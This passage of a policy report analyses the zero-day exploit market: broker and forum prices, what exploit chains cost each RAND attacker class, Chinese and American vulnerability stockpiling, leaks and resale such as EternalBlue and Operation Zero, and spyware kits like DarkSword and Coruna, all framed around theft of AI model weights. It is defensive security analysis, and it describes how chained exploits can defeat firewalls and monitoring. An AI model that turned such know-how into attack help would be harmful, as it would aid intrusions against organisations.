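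A broker's price list is weaker evidence, because it is partly advertising and the broker commits to nothing until an exploit passes its tests. The compilation estimates that brokers have historically paid 30 to 70 percent of their advertised maximum. As an example, it compares Operation Zero's offer of $20 million with the average of about $162,000 the broker paid for the eight stolen exploits. The comparison is poor because the $20 million was for a complete phone chain, the stolen exploits may have been for quite different things, and someone selling stolen goods is badly placed to bargain. Published prices can also be too low. Operation Zero's head, Sergey Zelenyuk, said in 2023 that rivals probably paid more than the prices on their outdated lists, and Crowdfense raised its published maximum from $3 million to $9 million the following year.

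Asking prices on forums are the weakest evidence of all, because they show only what a seller wants for an exploit that may not exist. The seller of the $200,000 Exchange exploit in the table referred to flaws that Microsoft patched in 2021. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) describes a chain offered at $17,000 for exclusive rights, or $900 to $3,000 without them, with a claimed reliability of 95 percent. Crowdfense offers roughly 150 to 200 times the exclusive price for a chain through Safari, so anyone who had one would have little reason to sell it for $17,000.

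The gap is smaller for server software, but Crowdfense's advertised price for a working WordPress exploit is still five times what the seller asked on the forum. Some sellers may be unable or unwilling to deal with a broker who checks their identity, and others are probably selling something that doesn't work. Crowdfense may also pay much less than it advertises. Forum listings also leave out private deals, which Kaspersky thinks make up a significant part of the trade and which may include the better exploits.

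### What sellers advertised on forums in 2026

BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, studied advertisements for zero-day exploits on criminal sites from January to October 2026. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports that 32 percent of the offers were for Microsoft products, including Windows, Office, Outlook and the remote desktop service. WordPress accounted for 15 percent, nearly all of them for plug-ins by other developers. Linux and Fortinet accounted for 7 percent each, though *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (CNews, 2026) gives Fortinet's share as 8 percent.

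Remote code execution was the most common type, at 34 percent, followed by privilege escalation at 27 percent and the disclosure of confidential information at 10 percent. A basic exploit chain combines the first two types, so an attacker could in principle assemble one from forum purchases alone. The exploits on offer also target many products that ordinary companies use.

BI.ZONE did not confirm that the exploits worked. Sellers claimed in only a quarter of the advertisements that the exploit worked on current versions of the software, so the others might fail against a company that updates promptly. In 34 percent of the advertisements, sellers said that the attacker needed no password or other credentials, and 44 percent of the offers concerned systems reachable from the internet.

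Some deals closed in less than six hours, which suggests that buyers were either confident or careless. According to CNews, 77 percent of the advertised flaws were never publicly described. If the exploits are real, many of them still work against updated systems. But a made-up exploit would never be publicly described either, so the figure doesn't show how many of them were real.

### What a chain costs each class of attacker

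These prices can be roughly compared with the budgets RAND assigns to its classes of attacking operation: $10,000 for OC2 (lone professionals), $1 million for OC3 (criminal syndicates and insiders), $10 million for OC4 (standard state operations) and $1 billion for OC5 (top-priority state operations).

An attacker could take full control of a Linux server behind a company's Fortinet firewall with two exploits, each of which costs $100,000 at Crowdfense's prices. The attacker uses the first to get through the firewall, logs in to the server with a stolen password, and uses the second, a Linux privilege escalation, to gain full rights there. If the server is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others, the attacker may also need a $500,000 exploit to break out of it.

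| Purchase | Cost | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One remote exploit and one privilege escalation, forum averages | $160,000 | 16 times the budget | 16% | 1.6% | 0.016% |
| Two remote exploits and one privilege escalation, forum averages | $260,000 | 26 times | 26% | 2.6% | 0.026% |
| Fortinet and Linux exploits, Crowdfense's prices | $200,000 | 20 times | 20% | 2% | 0.02% |
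| The same with a virtual machine escape | $700,000 | 70 times | 70% | 7% | 0.07% |
| Zero-click iPhone chain, Crowdfense's highest price | $7 million | 700 times | 7 times | 70% | 0.7% |

A lone professional can't buy any of these. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 1-day with mass shell access* (2026) describes an exploit for an unnamed product on about a thousand systems, and even that is priced at $11,000, slightly more than the whole OC2 budget. RAND still gives such attackers some chance of success with an individual zero-day. They would presumably have to find it themselves, probably in a less closely examined product, and they have several weeks, which is long enough for some of the searches that Ablon and Bogart's interviewees described.

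A criminal syndicate can afford a short exploit chain but not many failed purchases. It can't count on Crowdfense accepting it as a customer, because ForkLog reports that the company sells to the United States and its allies, so it has to rely on forums or private contacts. If half the exploits it buys don't work, it will need to buy two on average for each one that does. The three-exploit chain would then cost $520,000 at forum prices, more than half the syndicate's budget, before any other expenses.

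For a state, the purchase price is a minor expense even in a standard operation. But the exploits may not last as long as the operation. In Ablon and Bogart's data, the bought exploits that died lasted 1.4 years on average. If all bought exploits had that mean life and a constant risk of dying, the three in the $700,000 chain would have only about a 12 percent chance of all surviving a year-long OC4 operation. Replacing those that failed would cost about $500,000 on average, bringing the total to $1.2 million, still only 12 percent of the OC4 budget.

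A syndicate also can't afford zero-days at scale. At $100,000 each, it can buy two exploits for $200,000, but fifty would cost $5 million, which is five times its budget and half the budget of a standard state operation.

These figures understate what a government pays a broker. Crowdfense's list gives the prices it pays researchers, and an agency that buys the finished product also pays for the broker's work and profit.

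### Fixed costs and the cost of exposure

RAND objects to measuring the difficulty of an attack by the price of the exploits, for example by reasoning that breaking into a system through Chrome costs $500,000 because a Chrome exploit costs that much to buy or develop. A state that already holds the exploit has already spent that money, and it can reuse its staff, servers and tools. The relevant cost for its decision is the marginal cost of one more operation, which can be very low. TrendAI describes campaigns that used a single edge-device exploit against hundreds of victims. Spread over 200 victims, a $100,000 exploit would cost $500 per victim.

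Reuse has a price of its own, since every operation may lead somebody to discover the exploit. Let *F* be the cost of replacing the exploit, *m* the other costs of one more operation, and *q* the chance that an operation exposes it. The expected cost of using the exploit once more is

*m* + *qF*.

If exposure would force the state to replace the whole $700,000 chain, a 1 percent chance of exposure adds $7,000 to the expected cost of each operation, and a 10 percent chance adds $70,000. If exposure is certain, the state pays the full price each time and may need months to find a replacement. Nobody outside the agencies knows *q*, the probability of exposure. It presumably depends on the target, and a leading AI developer with good monitoring should be riskier to attack than a company that keeps no records of its network activity.

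The gain from stealing a model could easily outweigh these costs. The most expensive chain in the table costs $7 million, about 9 percent of the estimated cost of training GPT-4. Even if the theft were certain to expose the chain, a state that expected to succeed and valued the model at its training cost would gain far more than the chain cost. It would still have reason to try the cheaper firewall exploit or a stolen password before risking the phone chain.

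## How governments collect and keep unknown vulnerabilities

States buy exploits, and their agencies also employ researchers, hire contractors and exchange flaws with allied services. China requires companies to tell the government about flaws before a patch exists. These sources supply new flaws year after year, so a state can hold dozens of zero-days at once. It must decide which ones to keep secret, and each flaw it keeps also leaves its own companies' computers vulnerable.

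### Researchers, contractors and competitions

US agencies find some flaws themselves and get others from contractors, commercial sellers and foreign partner governments, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. RAND cites reports that Vault 7, a 2017 leak of CIA files, showed the agency had zero-day exploits for iPhones and Android phones, the three main desktop operating systems, several makes of router and four web browsers.

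The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, compared this supply with China's in *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025). DeSombre Bernsen describes zero-days as a strategic resource and asks whether the United States can acquire enough of them for the operations it wants to run. Uren (2025) summarises the report's answer as a warning that the country must strengthen its exploit development to remain competitive. DeSombre Bernsen interviewed security researchers, intelligence officials and senior people at firms that develop exploits, and some of them would benefit if the government bought more exploits.

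China began keeping its researchers' findings in the country several years before it made reporting them compulsory. In 2017 the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, stopped researchers from travelling to foreign hacking contests such as Pwn2Own. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), another Atlantic Council study, quotes the head of the security company Qihoo 360 as saying that flaws are "important strategic resources" and "should stay in China". Another company, Beijing Chaitin, said it would give priority to a database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

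Some Chinese research grants also fund work that finds flaws in foreign products. The industry ministry's pilot project on internet-connected cars funded at least 61 research contracts, and researchers who probably worked under six of them published attacks on cars from several brands, including Tesla. Until 2021, though, the state received only the flaws that people chose to report.

### China's 2021 reporting rules

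China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect in September 2021. They apply to companies doing business in China, including foreign ones. A vulnerability report passes through several organisations before it can reach China's intelligence service.

1. A company learns of a flaw in its product, either from its own staff or from an outsider. It must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* adds that companies must set up a way to receive such reports and keep logs for at least six months.
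2. The ministry enters the report in its own database, which it does not publish. It must share the data with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, the national centre that responds to computer emergencies.
3. CNCERT/CC runs a second database and distributes its contents to partner organisations, officially so that they can protect their customers. The partners include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem, and a university centre that studies "attack and defense".

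The duty seems to cover flaws in other companies' products too. Cary and Del Rosso cite the case of Alibaba Cloud, which Chinese regulators suspended from a partnership because it had not reported a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program.

China's rules leave an independent researcher who finds a flaw with few options besides telling the vendor, which then has two days to tell the ministry. The researcher may not publish details before a patch is available without coordinating with both the product's owner and the ministry, and may not release code that demonstrates the flaw. The researcher also may not share the flaw with anyone abroad except a foreign vendor, according to The Strategist's *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*.

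The text does not require anyone to report to the intelligence service. Cary, speaking to The World (2024), compared the arrangement to the United States requiring all companies and researchers to report flaws to CISA, its civilian cyber defence agency, and then telling the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) to become CISA's partners on the database.

Under the procedure above, the vendor often knows about a vulnerability before the state does, because the vendor has to report it, although RAND describes the law as requiring disclosure to the state first. The state still learns of the flaw before a patch exists, but this advantage may not last long. Cary and Del Rosso cite the security company Mandiant's figure of nine days between report and patch in 2018 and 2019, which would leave about a week after the 48-hour deadline.

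### Flaws that go straight to the intelligence service

The Ministry of State Security gets flaws more directly, through a database called CNNVD that its 13th Bureau oversees. Security companies that want to be official supporters of the database must submit a quota of flaws each year. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws, including five rated critical, the highest grade on the standard severity scale. The programme grew from 15 companies in 2016 to 151 in 2023. From the quotas, Cary and Del Rosso calculate that the companies together must employ at least 1,190 researchers and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones.

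How many of these the ministry could use at any one time depends on how long they stay unpatched. Yearly intake times average life, as before, gives the size of a steady stock:

| Flaws counted | Per year | Usable for | Held at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions, if vendors patch them as fast as in Mandiant's data | 1,955 | 9 days | 48 |
| Critical ones only, patched as fast | 141 | 9 days | 3 |
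| Critical ones only, if vendors do not hear of them for a year | 141 | 1 year | 141 |
| Critical ones only, if they last as long as the exploits Ablon and Bogart studied | 141 | 6.9 years | 973 |

The last row is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. A stock with such long-lived flaws would take decades to approach that size, and the programme was still small in 2016. Different companies may also submit the same flaw, or flaws in products that no intelligence service cares about, and a critical flaw is not a working exploit. However, the quotas are minimums, so companies may submit more. Outsiders cannot count what the companies deliver, because the database attributes none of its published entries to them. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* concludes that China "likely" has one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws, but it infers this from the laws, competitions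 and contractors.

### Evidence that the flaws are used

The best evidence concerns CNNVD and predates the 2021 rules. In 2017, Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, compared the dates on which the database published flaws. The average delay was 13 days, according to The Strategist, but a statistical analysis suggested that the Ministry of State Security held back highly critical flaws while its hackers used them. After this came out, the ministry removed the historical data from its website. The removal is suspicious, but it does not prove what caused the delays.

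The evidence on the 2021 rules is circumstantial. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the rules. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is not enough to establish a trend. VulnCheck (2026) found that more exploits of newly catalogued flaws were attributed to China-linked groups in 2025, but better in-house research, more purchases or better detection by defenders could equally explain the increase.

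Publication figures suggest that the ministry may not be passing some reports on to vendors. CNCERT/CC's database for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, listed a few hundred new flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso reason that if the ministry had passed reports on, the vendors would have issued patches and the entries would have appeared after a delay. One foreign company that complied with the rules told them that it received no reports from the ministry about its own products, while reports from researchers in China fell sharply. This is a single company, and researchers might also have stopped looking for such flaws or reporting them. But if vendors aren't hearing about flaws that the state knows about, those flaws can stay usable for much longer than nine days.

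Cary and Del Rosso don't trace any individual flaw from a compulsory report to an attack. The same report can be used for both attack and defence, and they think the system probably helps Chinese defenders too. If the ministry lets security companies see the reports, they can write rules to detect an attack before a patch is ready. The ministry also helps some mobile app developers fix flaws.

### How the United States decides what to keep

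American companies and researchers have no general duty to report flaws to the government. When an agency obtains one, an interagency review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process decides whether to tell the vendor. "Equities" are the agencies' competing interests. The government created the process in 2010 and kept it classified until 2014, when it denied a news report that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw for years. Michael Daniel, then President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that before 2014 the NSA had reviewed its flaws only internally.

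The agency that finds a flaw sends a description and a recommendation to the secretariat, which has one business day to notify the other agencies. These include the CIA, the NSA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. Each has five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect its work, and the board votes if the agencies can't agree. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to do so. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign adversaries are using the flaw.

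The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out the current criteria for disclosing a flaw. Disclosure is the default unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Agencies are to consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find and exploit the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether the vendor would fix it and users would install the patch. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for operations, and also consider relations with industry and other countries.

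Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that officials can judge the damage. She told Zero Day that Microsoft itself struggles to do so, because resellers and manufacturers build its code into medical devices, banking machines and other products that it doesn't track.

Agencies may withhold from the board any flaw they buy under a non-disclosure agreement or receive from a foreign agency under a memorandum of understanding. They must tell the chair about each one, but they don't have to submit it for a decision. A seller needs a non-disclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same exploit to other customers. The exemption therefore covers purchased flaws that somebody else is especially likely to hold, which makes the case for telling the affected product's vendor unusually strong.

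### How many flaws the United States keeps

Officials have long said that the government discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviews. The only public annual count is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In the 2023 fiscal year, the agencies disclosed 39 flaws, including 29 new submissions and ten that the board had kept secret in earlier years. The appendix gives no figure for flaws retained and reports that nobody in the intelligence community tracks whether vendors patched the ones disclosed.

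If 2023 was a typical year and the stock of retained flaws stayed the same size, the agencies must have kept at least ten new flaws to replace the ten they released. On this rough estimate, they disclosed 29 of at least 39 new flaws, or at most 74 percent. The official figure of 90 percent could still be right if it includes flaws disclosed after years of use, or if the agencies were reducing an older stock in 2023.

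If the agencies add ten flaws a year, they would hold 20 if they keep each one for two years on average, and 50 if they keep it for five. The true number added each year would be higher, because other retained flaws leave the stock when outsiders find them or vendors remove them by accident. Dozens therefore seems a reasonable guess for the reviewed flaws alone. This estimate rests on one year's data and excludes exempt purchases and flaws from foreign partners.

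The review is a policy that any president can change, and the only requirement is to notify the intelligence committees in Congress. Jason Healey, a former government cybersecurity strategist, warned in Zero Day that the Trump administration might reverse the default, so that agencies keep a flaw unless there is a reason to disclose it. In *After the Flood* (September 2026), Healey and Daniel argued that the process must change because of the number of flaws AI systems are about to find. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes a similar argument for coordinating disclosure nationally and internationally. The government has also announced Gold Eagle, a programme that uses AI to help coordinate the handling of flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts say the programme's promises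 are overblown, though it may help organisations decide what to patch first.

### Two zero-days and fifty

RAND treats access to zero-days at scale as a separate attack vector because monitoring software and a modest number of protective layers can stop an attacker with two zero-days but may fail against one with 50. An attacker with two might use one to get through the firewall and the other to take over a server. If the model weights are on another machine with different software, the attacker then needs a third exploit or a stolen password. Meanwhile, the monitoring software may raise an alarm, and once the company's staff investigate, the attacker may lose both exploits.

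An attacker with 50 zero-day exploits is more likely to have one for each product in the way. Monitoring tools have flaws of their own, so one of the exploits may disable them or hide the intrusion from them. A failed attempt also sets the attacker back less, since they can return with different exploits. Adding another ordinary layer of defence therefore does much less to stop this attacker than one with fewer exploits.

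RAND bases the claim on reasoning and expert judgement, without a calculation or a documented break-in, and its experts differed widely on whether attackers have direct access to zero-days at scale. The estimates above give some reason to think that leading states have such access. Under fairly modest assumptions, either the American review process or the Chinese quotas could supply a stock of 50. But the size of a stock is weak evidence of whether a state could break into a particular target. All fifty exploits may be for phones and office programs rather than the Linux servers that hold the weights, and an agency may refuse to risk its best ones on a company that watches its network closely.

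### Keeping a flaw or disclosing it

The case for keeping flaws secret is that agencies use them to break into the computers of foreign governments, terrorists and other hackers, and a patch closes that way in. Disclosure also wastes the labour that went into the exploit and may reveal how an agency works. If rivals rarely find the same flaws, a patch gives the public little protection. Lawfare concluded in 2017 that the US government might be stockpiling "just enough", based on Ablon and Bogart's estimate that outsiders find 5.7 percent of stockpiled flaws a year. It cited two security specialists, Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, who saw no clear evidence that Russian and Chinese zero-days overlap with American ones.

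That low percentage applies to a single flaw. If an agency holds 50 flaws and each has an independent 5.7 percent chance of becoming public within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.943^50, or about 95 percent. At the 13 percent rate from the same study's survival data, the chance is over 99 percent, and the agency should expect to lose six or seven flaws in a year. Such losses are fairly harmless if the finder tells the vendor, but not if a rival intelligence service finds the flaw and keeps it secret.

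As long as an agency keeps a vulnerability secret, everyone who uses the affected product remains exposed, so the agency benefits while others bear most of the risk. Thieves can also steal the exploits, and low rates of independent discovery don't protect against theft. Lawfare acknowledges that the 2017 defence of stockpiling leaves out this danger.

Whether a government should keep or disclose a flaw probably depends on the flaw. A flaw is a good candidate for retention if mainly foreign targets use the product, but a poor one if the product is a firewall that protects thousands of domestic companies, even if the flaw is just as useful to an intelligence agency.

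### Consequences for AI developers

If the NSA keeps secret a flaw in a product that an American AI developer uses, the developer can't patch it, and a foreign service that has found the same flaw can use it to get closer to the model weights. The developer has no seat on the board that decides whether to disclose such flaws. Officials who judge a flaw mainly by how many people it endangers could also overlook that a break-in at one company might let an attacker steal a frontier model.

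Still, a developer may benefit from its government's stockpile. An agency with access to a foreign intelligence service's computers might learn of a planned theft in time to warn the company. The board can also disclose a flaw only to selected organisations. It could advise a few AI developers to switch off a vulnerable feature while agencies keep using the flaw elsewhere, though more people would then know about it.

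China's rules expose developers more immediately. A developer that does business in China would have to report a flaw in its own software to the industry ministry within two days, even if it had no patch. A developer that does no business there faces a similar risk if any of its suppliers do, because those suppliers must report flaws in equipment the developer may depend on.

A developer's own government may also want the weights. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, but warns that security is much harder to achieve in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic organisations. In those countries, a flaw that a developer reports to the state for defensive purposes could help the state's hackers break into that developer's systems.

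## How exploits spread through leaks, resale and spyware firms

A state that keeps an exploit secret may not remain the only one that has it. Other attackers have obtained exploits from well-funded teams through leaks, break-ins and dishonest employees, and spyware firms supply exploits to customers who could not build their own. The added danger for an AI developer depends largely on whether the exploits still work on updated machines when weaker attackers get them.

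### Stolen and leaked state exploits

The NSA developed EternalBlue, an exploit for the file-sharing service in Windows. It needs no password and gives the attacker control of any vulnerable machine it can reach over the network. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it, along with other stolen tools. Within three months, two of the most destructive attacks on record, WannaCry and NotPetya, had used EternalBlue. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) attributes WannaCry to North Korea and links NotPetya to Russia.

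Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, a month before the leak, reportedly because the NSA had warned it. WannaCry began 59 days after the patch and NotPetya 105 days after, so EternalBlue was an n-day in both attacks. Without the warning, the same attackers would have had a zero-day that worked on fully updated machines. NotPetya could also take passwords from an infected computer's memory and use them to log in to others, so a company that had patched all but one of its computers could still lose many of them.

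An insider leaked Vault 7, the CIA files that WikiLeaks began publishing in March 2017. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the leak in 2022. WikiLeaks published mostly documents and held back much of the working code, so Vault 7 gave other attackers less to use directly than the Shadow Brokers did. But a skilled reader may need only a description of an attack. Cisco's engineers found a flaw in more than 300 models of the company's network switches by reading the documents, and they had no patch ready. Until Cisco released one, anyone who could reconstruct the attack could use it on fully updated switches.

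EpMe is a more worrying case because outsiders did not know that it had spread. It was a Windows privilege escalation exploit written by the Equation Group, a team that researchers widely identify with the NSA. In 2021 the security company Check Point concluded that a Chinese group known as APT31 had made its own version from EpMe's files in 2014 and used it from at least 2015 until Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017. EpMe itself became public only the following month, when the Shadow Brokers leaked it. Until Check Point compared the two exploits, APT31 appeared to have found the flaw on its own.

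Check Point could not establish how APT31 obtained the files. The Chinese hackers may have captured them when the Americans attacked a Chinese network or when both groups were inside a third party's network, or they may have broken into the Equation Group's own systems. The first two possibilities require no breach at the agency, because an agency that runs an exploit on someone else's computer risks exposing a copy to anyone monitoring that computer.

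The earlier formula for the cost of exposure leaves out this risk. If a rival copies the exploit and says nothing, the agency doesn't need to replace it and may not know it was copied, but the rival can still use it to harm others.

### The executive who sold to Operation Zero

Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams stole eight exploit components from his employer, Trenchant, and sold them to a Russian broker. Trenchant, part of the American defence company L3Harris, finds zero-days and sells exploits for them to the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It had meant to sell the stolen components only to the US government and selected allies. Williams, an Australian, had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency before joining Trenchant. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to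 87 Months* does not name the broker, but the Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) identifies it as Operation Zero, which publicly offers up to $20 million for phone exploits.

Williams signed several written contracts, each setting a price for the exploit and further payments for support. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received about $1.3 million. An exploit often has to be adjusted when the target software changes, so by paying for support the broker was buying some of the skill of Williams's employer as well as its code.

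In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools, and Trenchant put Williams in charge of the investigation. The company dismissed one of his subordinates, and Williams kept stealing. According to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*, he was still selling exploits when he met FBI agents to discuss the case in 2025. He also kept selling them after learning that a different broker, in South Korea, was using code he had sold.

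Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and on 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison. In May the court ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, on top of an earlier $1.3 million. The $10 million alone is more than seven times what he received. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, the Department of Justice's figure for the loss. That figure is based on what Williams told the FBI, which was that he thought just two of the eight tools were worth about that much.

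Prosecutors said the tools were "incredibly powerful" and could have given Russia access to millions of devices. The defence replied that they were unclassified commercial products, that Williams had chosen those least likely to do harm, and that nobody had shown he knew or intended that the broker would resell them to a government. Outsiders can't judge how dangerous the tools were, because both sides were arguing over the length of his sentence and the Department of Justice did not name the products the exploits worked on. The defence's point about intent also has little bearing on the harm, because the broker openly advertised that it served the Russian government.

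On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies, MeriTalk reported. The Treasury's central allegation, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, is that Operation Zero resold the stolen exploits to at least one unauthorised user. The State Department separately sanctioned Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, in the first use of a law against the theft of American trade secrets.

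OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026) lists Oleg Kucherov. According to Yep.uz (2026), the Treasury suspects him of belonging to Trickbot, a Russian cybercrime group, and says he had worked with Operation Zero. That work put a suspected criminal hacker in contact with a firm that sells to a state, but it does not show that Trickbot received any exploits. The same round of sanctions covered a second exploit broker, Advance Security Solutions.

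The sanctions freeze any property the targets have under American jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with them. The sanctions may discourage researchers in other countries from selling to Operation Zero, but they can't recover the exploits, and a broker whose main customers are Russian can probably keep operating without American ones.

### Renting exploits from surveillance vendors

A commercial surveillance vendor saves its customer the work of finding, testing and combining exploits. The vendor provides the software that infects the phone and collects the data, and replaces exploits when patches stop them from working. The customer, usually a government agency, chooses whom to spy on and may never handle the exploit code.

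DarkSword, an iPhone exploit chain that Google found in 2025, shows what such a product has to do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes an attack that starts when the victim opens a web page. A script on the page checks the device and fetches an exploit for its version of iOS. That exploit runs the attacker's code inside Safari, which Apple keeps in a restricted area called a sandbox. Two more exploits get the code out, first into the process that handles graphics and then into a system service with wider rights. A fourth takes control of the core of the operating system, and the spyware can then copy messages, photographs and passwords. DarkSword used six flaws in all, because it had different ones for different iOS versions and needed another to get around a protection in Apple's processors.

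PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor, used DarkSword in Turkey in November 2025, and one of its customers used it in Malaysia two months later. An unidentified group used it against people in Saudi Arabia, and a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on Ukrainian websites. Some of these users had plainly not written DarkSword themselves. The group targeting people in Saudi Arabia used a faulty loader that sent every phone the exploit for the same version of the operating system, whichever version the phone was running. A comment in Russian in the copy on the Ukrainian websites suggests that the programmer didn't know whether one line was still necessary and left it in to be safe.

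Three of the six flaws were zero-days when attackers used them. But the chain also needed both flaws in the core of the operating system, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's table lists neither as a zero-day. A fully updated iPhone would therefore apparently have stopped every DarkSword attack that Google saw, although some victims may have been only days or weeks behind on updates.

A $7 million iPhone chain becomes more affordable when ten customers share it, at $700,000 each before the vendor's profit. But each new customer also raises the risk of discovery. If every customer has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing the chain in a year, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). The vendor must then find replacements often, and its customers pay for them.

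### Coruna, from spies to thieves

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a larger iPhone exploit kit through three sets of users in one year. The kit contained 23 exploits, arranged in five complete chains, for iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. In February 2025 Google caught a surveillance company's customer using parts of it. That summer the suspected Russian group that later used DarkSword was sending it to selected visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial sites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited and searched it for cryptocurrency. They carelessly published a test version on one site, which gave Google the exploits' internal names.

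Nobody has explained in public how the kit changed hands. Google thinks there is an active market for "second hand" exploits. Apple had patched the newest browser flaw that Coruna exploits in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit. The criminals were therefore attacking people who had not updated their phones for nearly two years, and there are evidently enough such people to make the attacks worthwhile.

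The kit's origin is also uncertain. Rocky Cole, a founder of the security company iVerify, told a webinar that an American origin was "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", Nextgov reported. The notes in the code are in fluent English. Kaspersky (2026) compared the code with that of Operation Triangulation, the campaign against its own employees, and concluded that the same author wrote both sets of exploits for the operating system's core. Two of the exploits in Coruna's set date from after Kaspersky exposed Triangulation in 2023, so the developer had kept working on them. Russian officials blame the NSA for Triangulation, but Kaspersky's comparison does not establish who wrote the exploits.

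The most advanced exploits in Coruna defeat Apple's protections with methods that had never been public, and the criminals who obtained them will still be able to use those methods after the flaws are patched. A group that has studied the methods can combine them with a newly found flaw, and finding one flaw is much less work than building a whole exploit chain from scratch.

### Who used zero-days in 2025

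Google publishes a yearly count of zero-days, which it defines as flaws that somebody exploited maliciously before a patch was publicly available. The count includes flaws that the vendor already knew about but had not fixed, and excludes any that sit unused in a stockpile. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

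Of the 90, 43 were in products made for organisations, the highest number and share so far. Of these, 21 were in security and networking products, including firewalls and the gateways employees use to connect from home. The other 47 were in phones, desktop operating systems, browsers and similar products. Browsers accounted for less than a tenth of the total, far below their share in 2021 and 2022.

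Google could link only 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 to a user, according to SecurityWeek's *Google: Half of 2025's 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises*. The other 48, or 53 percent, have no known user.

| User | Confirmed | Likely | Total | Share of the 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance vendors and their customers | 15 | 3 | 18 | 43% |
| State espionage groups | 12 | 3 | 15 | 36% |
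| Financially motivated groups | Not given separately | Not given separately | 9 | 21% |

It was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to surveillance vendors than to state espionage groups. The lead is only three flaws, and the 48 unattributed ones could easily reverse it. Counting individual flaws also favours the vendors, because they mostly attack phones. Several of the phone chains found in 2025 needed three or more flaws, whereas a single flaw in a firewall can be enough to enter a company. The vendors' 18 flaws may therefore make up only a handful of complete phone chains. Many of the vendors' customers are governments, so the comparison is better evidence of who supplies exploits than of who orders the spying.

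Groups linked to China exploited at least ten of the 15 zero-days attributed to state groups, twice as many as in 2024 but fewer than the 12 of 2023. Charrier and colleagues also see signs that these groups now share exploits faster, because more of them attack the same flaw soon after it becomes public. The number of zero-days attributed to North Korean groups fell from five in 2024 to none in 2025. Those groups may have stopped using zero-days, or avoided being caught.

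The nine flaws used for profit are the best public evidence that criminals get zero-days while they still work. From at least 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch was available, attackers used one or two flaws in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use for finance and personnel records. In late September, extortionists using the name CL0P emailed executives at many of these companies, saying they had the data. That name is mostly used by a group Google calls FIN11. FIN11 and related groups used zero-days in four of the five years from 2021 to 2025.

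In July 2025 another group, which overlaps with the Russian criminal organisation Evil Corp, used a zero-day in the file-compression program WinRAR. Google had never seen this group break in with a zero-day before. Other attackers were using the same flaw at the same time, apparently including a Russian group that both spies and steals money. The groups may have found the flaw independently, but it is at least as likely that they bought it from the same seller.

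These figures cover only attacks that somebody detected and made public. The undercount is probably worst for the products that matter most to an AI developer. Most firewalls and routers can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers, so Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 zero-days in network edge devices is too low. They also suspect that the recorded fall in browser attacks is partly due to attackers hiding better. Criminals are likely to be overrepresented among the known cases because extortionists announce themselves to their victims. A state that used a zero-day once against a carefully chosen company may not appear at all.

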